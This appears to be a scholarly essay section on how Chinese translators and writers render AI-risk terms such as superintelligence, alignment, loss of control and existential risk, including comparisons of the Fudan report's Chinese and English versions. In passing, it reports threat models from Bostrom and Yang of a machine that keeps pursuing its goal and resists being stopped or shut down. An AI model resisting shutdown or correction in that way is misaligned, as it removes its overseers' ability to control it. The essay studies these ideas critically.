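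| Term | Literal meaning | Competing forms | Earliest dated use found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) | Man-made intelligence | 人工智慧, usual in Taiwan | 1981, name of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| 奇点 (singularity, of machines) | Singular point | None found | October 2011, title of Kurzweil's book in Chinese |
| 超级智能 (superintelligence) | Super intelligence | 超级智慧, 超智慧, 超智能 | 2015, title of Bostrom's book in Chinese |
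| 智能爆炸 (intelligence explosion) | Explosion of intelligence | 智力爆炸 | None found |
| 通用人工智能 (AGI) | General-purpose artificial intelligence | 人工一般智能 | June 2019, Han, who calls it the usual form |
| 失控 (loss of control) | To lose control | 不可控制 ("uncontrollable") | 2010, title of Kelly's book in Chinese |
| 对齐 (alignment) | To line up | 友好 ("friendly"), for a related idea | January 2026, Chen and colleagues |
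| 存在论风险 (ontological risk) | Risk concerning the theory of being | 生存危机 ("survival crisis") | July 2026, the Fudan report |

The undated Chinese translation of Yudkowsky's paper contains several of these terms and may be older than some of the dates given for them. It could also mislead anyone searching for first uses, because in it Yudkowsky calls the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop the first use of the term 人工智能, although he was writing about the English term "artificial intelligence". The Fudan bibliography could mislead in a similar way. Yang's team give an English document of 2017 the Chinese title 伦理对齐设计 ("ethically aligned design"), which shows how they translated "aligned" in 2026, not which word Chinese writers used in 2017.

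### Intelligence, ability and wisdom

The word 智能, from 智 ("intelligence" or "wisdom") and 能 ("ability"), is much older than computers. According to the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of political writings, a ruler should leave 智能 to his subordinates and concentrate on using it. 人工 means man-made in 人工湖 ("artificial lake"), but in 人工翻译 ("human translation") it means done by a person rather than a machine. Han explains 人工智能 literally, as intellectual ability that humans invent and make themselves. The Japanese term, 人工知能, differs by only one character, so one country may have taken the term from the other, but it isn't clear which.

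智能 also translates "smart", so a product described as 智能 need not be very intelligent. 智能合约 is the Chinese for "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a blockchain. Yang and colleagues quote the legal scholar Michèle Finck's complaint that such programs are neither smart nor contracts. They call their own proposed agreement between people and machines a 智能契约 ("intelligent contract"), which keeps 智能 but replaces 合约, the commercial word for a contract, with 契约, the word used in 社会契约 ("social contract"). The English names use the same noun and translate 智能 differently.

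Yudkowsky's translator uses three words for "intelligence" more or less interchangeably: 智能, 智力 (mental ability, the word in "intelligence test") and 智慧 (which often means wisdom). The translator renders Good's "intelligence explosion" as 智力爆炸 and "superintelligence" sometimes as 超级智慧 and sometimes as 超智慧, but calls a machine in a psychological experiment a 超智能 computer. The form that later became standard, 超级智能, appears in the translated title of Bill Hibbard's *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

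The choice of word can affect how plausible an argument sounds. A reader who takes 超级智慧 as "super wisdom" may find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe, because we expect a wise being to have good goals. But the word is not evidence of an author's opinion. In Taiwan, 人工智慧 is the normal term for AI. Wang and Ma call an intelligent being a 智慧体, yet they don't expect a superintelligence to become compassionate by itself.

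### Old words in new uses

In mathematics, a 奇点 is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. In physics, it is a point where the equations give infinite values, for example for density. The English word "singularity" already had these meanings, so a translator who looked it up would find 奇点 in the dictionary. Two translators could choose the word independently, so its presence in two Chinese texts is very weak evidence that the texts are connected.

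The scientific sense may still influence how people imagine the singularity. Han reassures readers that the change in human nature, unlike the singularity, will not burst out in an instant. Such a burst sounds more like the Big Bang than Kurzweil's forecast. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, and a quantity that doubles every ten years has the same percentage growth rate in 2045 as in 1945.

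失控 is an everyday word for what happens when a driver loses control of a car. It implies that somebody had control before. Han attributes to pessimists the stronger claim that artificial agents are ultimately 不可控制 ("uncontrollable"), which could be true even of a machine that nobody had ever controlled. 失控 also suggests a fault or an accident, so it suits Zhai and Peng's comparison of a runaway machine with an aircraft or a dam. It suits Bostrom's argument less well, because the machine he describes could resist control while working perfectly.

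Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list 失控 (loss of control) with misuse among the dangers people see when they think of AI as a tool, a view they consider inadequate for superintelligence. Concordia AI (安远), whose framework they criticise, treats loss of control as one of four main types of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks. The two groups may disagree more about how much the word 失控 covers than about AI itself.

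对齐, the Chinese term for AI alignment, is also the everyday word for lining up soldiers or the edge of a paragraph. In 2006, Yudkowsky called his version of the goal "Friendly AI", which his translator rendered word for word as 友好人工智能. Yudkowsky explains that he capitalizes "Friendly" to distinguish the technical term from ordinary friendliness. The translator kept the explanation, but Chinese characters have no capital letters, so 友好 looks the same in both senses, and a Chinese reader could easily take the technical term to mean ordinary friendliness.

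Yang and colleagues apply the newer word, 对齐 ("alignment"), to two different kinds of problem. In a table that sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, they use 对齐化 ("alignment-type") for dilemmas that nobody can remove by writing code. In the next column, they give 价值对齐 ("value alignment") as an example of a problem that engineers can solve. They also object that alignment is one-way, with the machine adjusting to people, and propose 共契, a new term that the English version translates as "co-contracting". But the word 对齐 does not itself specify who has to move, since two people can line up by each taking a step.

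### Han's words for AGI, agents and the singleton

Han calls AGI 人工一般智能 instead of 通用人工智能. He explains in a note that 通用, which contains 用 ("use"), sounds strongly passive to him, while an AGI would equal human intelligence and be just as active. 一般 ("general") presents the machine as a counterpart to human intelligence. His word order also follows the English.

Han's objection that 通用 is too passive is reasonable, since people use the word for things like chargers that fit many devices. But Yudkowsky's translator calls humanity the first 通用智慧 ("general intelligence"), apparently without finding the word too passive for people. Han's alternative, 一般, also has a drawback. It can mean "ordinary" or even "so-so", so a reader might take 人工一般智能 to mean "mediocre artificial intelligence".

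The Fudan report shows how easily this confusion arises. Its authors state that the usual method of managing risk works for 一般 AI but fails for 通用智能 and superintelligence, so 一般 must mean "ordinary" there. In the abstract they contrast superintelligence with 一般人工智能, which could mean either ordinary AI or AGI. In the English version, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, have "conventional AI" in the first passage and "Artificial General Intelligence" in the second. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

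Han also treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as one thing. He says that scholars usually call strong AI either AGI or superintelligence, and defines it as a machine able to learn, act, set its own goals and solve problems independently, and to do any intellectual work a human can. This makes Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion harder to discuss, because one of its premises is that human-level machines will soon lead to machines above that level. Han mentions that an AGI might keep improving itself, but he has no separate name for the machine that would result. The Fudan authors separate AGI from superintelligence but sometimes call AGI "strong AI".

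Han coins 人工自为者 for "artificial agent". He rejects the common translation 代理 because it means acting on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does, whereas an agent in his sense acts independently. Chinese writers have to choose between words for these two senses because no single term covers both, as "agent" does in English. The Fudan paper uses 智能体 ("intelligent entity"), 能动体 ("active entity") and 行动者 ("one who acts") in different places. Yudkowsky's translator needs another word, 特工 ("secret agent"), for Agent Smith in *The Matrix*.

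Chinese philosophers also use 自为 to translate "for itself" in Hegel and Sartre, where it concerns self-consciousness. Han does not mention this association. He leaves open whether an artificial agent would be conscious, but asks whether it would need some equivalent of metabolism, growth and reproduction. He thinks it could hardly be a true 自为者 if people controlled everything it needed to exist. By that standard, even a very clever machine might not qualify if it depended on a power station run by people.

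Han's definitions also leave out the machine Bostrom worries about most. In his scheme, a strong AI sets its own goals, while a weak AI pursues goals that people set and stops whenever they want. Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues a goal people gave it but does not stop when they want, so it is neither. A writer who had learned the subject from Han's definitions would have no word for such a machine, which could make Bostrom's argument hard to state even for a writer who had no objection to it.

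独孤体 combines 独 ("alone"), 孤 ("solitary") and 体 ("body" or "entity"). It fits Han's interpretation of a singleton as a lone machine, and it echoes 独行侠, the lone hero of martial-arts fiction, which he mentions in the same paragraph. It is less suited to a world government, which Bostrom's term also covers. A reader who knows the concept only by Han's term would probably misunderstand it as he does.

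### "Existential risk" in Chinese

Bostrom uses "existential" to refer to whether humanity continues to exist and keeps its potential. The same English adjective is also used for existentialism, the philosophy of what it is like to exist as a human being. English readers can usually tell from context which sense is meant, but a Chinese translator has to choose between words with different meanings.

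The first choice for "existential" is 生存 ("survival"). Yudkowsky's translator calls an existential risk a 生存危机 and an existential catastrophe a 生存灾难. The word 生存 conveys "existential" clearly enough, but 危机 means "crisis", and a crisis has usually begun, so the Chinese sounds more alarming than the English. The translator does use 风险, the ordinary word for risk, in the title of Bostrom's collection on global catastrophic risks.

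The translation also narrows the second half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of potential, to cover only the potential to produce intelligent life. Under a permanent tyranny, people would have lost much of their potential, but intelligent life would still exist, so the translated definition wouldn't obviously apply.

Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster "bang", "crunch", "shriek" and "whimper". A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes humanity out, while the other three include futures in which some intelligent life continues but falls far short of what it could have become. The Chinese translator rendered "bang" as 爆炸变异, roughly "explosive mutation", and copied the sounds of the others as 克鲁其, 史瑞克 and 温帕. These three transliterations don't convey the English words' meanings, and 史瑞克 is also the Chinese name of the animated film character Shrek. A reader could learn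 from this that machines might kill everyone but would struggle to work out what the other disasters were.

存在 ("existence" or "to exist") looks like a closer match for "existential", but it is also an ordinary way of saying "there is", so 人工智能存在风险 normally means "there are risks in AI". Writers can avoid this reading by adding the suffix 性, as in 存在性风险. The Fudan paper uses both senses in the phrase 人工智能存在的存在论风险, "the ontological risk that exists in AI".

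The last part of that phrase is built on 存在论 ("ontology"), the philosophical study of being. Yang and colleagues use 存在论风险 for changes in the way people exist, and draw on Zhao's concept of an "ontological event" (存在论事件). In 2022 Zhao described this as an event that gives human life and thought a new origin. In 2023 he revised the definition to include any technology, body of knowledge, institution or belief powerful enough to change the structure of civilisation and the way people exist. Such an event need not kill anyone or even be bad. The invention of farming would presumably count. Yang's team also cite the philosopher Wang Tian'en (王天恩), who wrote in 2022 that both the independent evolution of humanlike machines and the merging of people with machines would have extraordinary ontological consequences.

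The sentence "superintelligence poses an existential risk to humanity" could therefore become:

- 超级智能给人类带来生存风险: humanity may not survive superintelligence.
- 超级智能给人类带来存在性风险: humanity's existence is at risk, in a sense that the reader has to work out.
- 超级智能给人类带来存在论风险: superintelligence may change what it is to be human.

Neither 生存风险 ("survival risk") nor 存在论风险 ("ontological risk") is an exact equivalent of Bostrom's "existential risk". Suppose that a century from now everyone is alive, healthy and comfortable, but machines make every decision. Humanity has survived, so the disaster described by 生存风险 has not happened, but the one described by 存在论风险, a deep change in human life, probably has. Bostrom's term would also cover this world if the loss of human potential was large and permanent, but it would not cover a deep change that left that potential intact. A translator who chooses 存在论风险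 can therefore turn a warning about extinction into a claim about the nature of being.

In his 2025 abstract on catastrophic risks, Yang sorts the possible terms by discipline, saying that philosophers write about an "existential problem", social scientists about "ontological risk" and scientists about "catastrophic risk". "Ontological risk" is a slightly surprising term to assign to social scientists, since ontology is a branch of philosophy. Bostrom also fits the scheme awkwardly. He is a philosopher and calls his subject existential, but his main topic is closest to the "catastrophic risk" that Yang assigns to scientists.

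The same event could belong under all three of Yang's headings. If a superintelligence enslaved humanity, scientists could estimate the likelihood, social scientists could study the new relations between people and machines, and philosophers could ask what a human life was worth under those relations. Yang's distinction is therefore more useful for identifying the question a writer is asking than for sorting dangers. His own solution, voluntary shutdown for the sake of humanity, addresses catastrophic risk. It would do little about an ontological risk that came from people's growing dependence on ordinary chatbots, because nobody would have a reason to order a shutdown.

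### The Fudan report in two languages

The English version of the Fudan report is a translation, although it is dated June 2026 and the Chinese version July 2026. The English version credits a three-person translation and review team, including two master's students who specialise in translation. If one of the coinages appeared in both versions, the cover dates would wrongly suggest that the English term came first.

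The translators usually render 生存论 as "existential" and 存在论 as "ontological":

| Chinese version | English version | Meaning in context |
|---|---|---|
| 与生存论相关的球状风险 | "a spherical risk of an existential nature" | A risk that arises in the relationships people live in |
| 存在论风险 | "ontological risks" | Risks that change the way people exist |
| 存在升级 | "existential evolution" | An upgrade of existence |
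| 生存压力 | "survival pressures" | The difficulty of staying alive |

An English reader who knows "existential" from Bostrom would misunderstand the first row, because 生存论 is the word Chinese translators of Martin Heidegger use for his analysis of human existence. It has no particular connection with extinction. Yang and colleagues take the idea of spherical risk from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who was strongly influenced by Heidegger. Sloterdijk thinks people always live inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a mother and child to the "globe" of a nation. Yang's team apply this to a person who becomes attached to a chatbot. One of the report's advisers, Wang Qingjie (王庆节) of the University of Macau, co-edited a thirty-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger.

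The Chinese introduction describes people as 被抛 ("thrown") into intelligent systems and 共在 ("being with") them. Both words are calques of Heidegger's German terms. The translators keep "thrown" but render 共在 as "symbiosis", a term from biology, although they use "being-with" in the discussion of Sloterdijk. A reader of the English introduction could therefore miss one of the clearest signs of Heidegger's influence.

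In Chinese, Yang and colleagues contrast ontological risks with 经验性风险 ("empirical risks"), which they attribute to narrow AI and AGI. The translators also omitted the empirical risks from the English introduction, which mentions only the ontological ones. The Chinese text first connects ontological risk with superintelligence, but a few pages later it attributes that risk to 一般人工智能 and reserves catastrophic risk for superintelligence. The English is more consistent, because the translators attribute both risks to superintelligence.

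The English version sometimes changes the subject itself. The Chinese authors write that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies the new risks of AGI, but the English version changes this to the risks of ASI. A footnote also has "ASI" instead of "superintelligence" in the web address of the open letter on superintelligence, so somebody probably ran an automatic replacement over the text. Counting "ASI" in the English version would therefore measure the translators' editing as much as the authors' interests.

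Another difference concerns a Google DeepMind scale that sorts AI systems by how independently they act. The Chinese version calls AI at the top level a 大师 ("great master"), while the English version calls it an "agent", which is correct. The Chinese term seems to come from a confusion with DeepMind's separate scale for ability, which has a level called "Virtuoso". Bostrom's critics and defenders need to keep ability and independence separate, because a system that excels at Go may have no plans for the world.

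### What a shared word proves

A calque is evidence that somebody met the foreign term, but not that the argument came with it. 超级智能 is plainly modelled on "superintelligence", but Yang and colleagues list several meanings in their glossary. The term can mean a machine more intelligent than people, which is close to Bostrom's sense, or an entity with self-awareness and first-person experience. They note that others regard superintelligence as mere rhetoric or a publicity strategy. A Chinese writer who argued that it was only publicity would have to use the word as often as one who feared superintelligence.

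Rare words are much better evidence of what a writer has read than common words are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 超级智能 appears in 95% of Chinese essays on superintelligence by people who have read Bostrom and 90% of those by people who have not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so finding the word barely changes the probability that the writer has read Bostrom. If 独孤体 appears in 2% of essays by people who have read Han and 0.01% of the rest, the ratio is 200. A later writer who used 独孤体 would almost certainly have come across Han's article or something based on it, and would have taken a somewhat altered version of an idea of Bostrom's from a Chinese source.

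Mistranslations can also help trace a phrase to a particular translation. Yudkowsky's "giant cheesecake fallacy" appears in Chinese translation as 大蛋糕谬误 ("big cake fallacy"). If a Chinese essay used that phrase, or named a disaster after Shrek, the wording would be hard to explain unless it came from a translation. 生存危机 ("survival crisis") would be much weaker evidence, because newspapers use it for struggling companies and endangered animals.

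A writer can also adopt an argument without using its name. Yang's account of how a superintelligence might resist a shutdown resembles instrumental convergence, but his abstract doesn't use that term. Searching for vocabulary therefore counts writers who borrowed only a word and misses those who borrowed the reasoning but described it in their own words.

Sometimes the translation itself creates a link between ideas. The Chinese term for a "public good", which economists use for things like clean air that everyone can benefit from, is 公共产品, literally "public product". The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has called AI safety a global public good. Yang and colleagues shorten this to "AI safety is a product" (AI安全是产品), and soon afterwards argue that AI ethics must move from "product" thinking to "practice" thinking. They also draw on the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh for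 this contrast, so their argument doesn't depend on the wording alone. But the English version uses "global public good", so an English reader would not see the connection to products.
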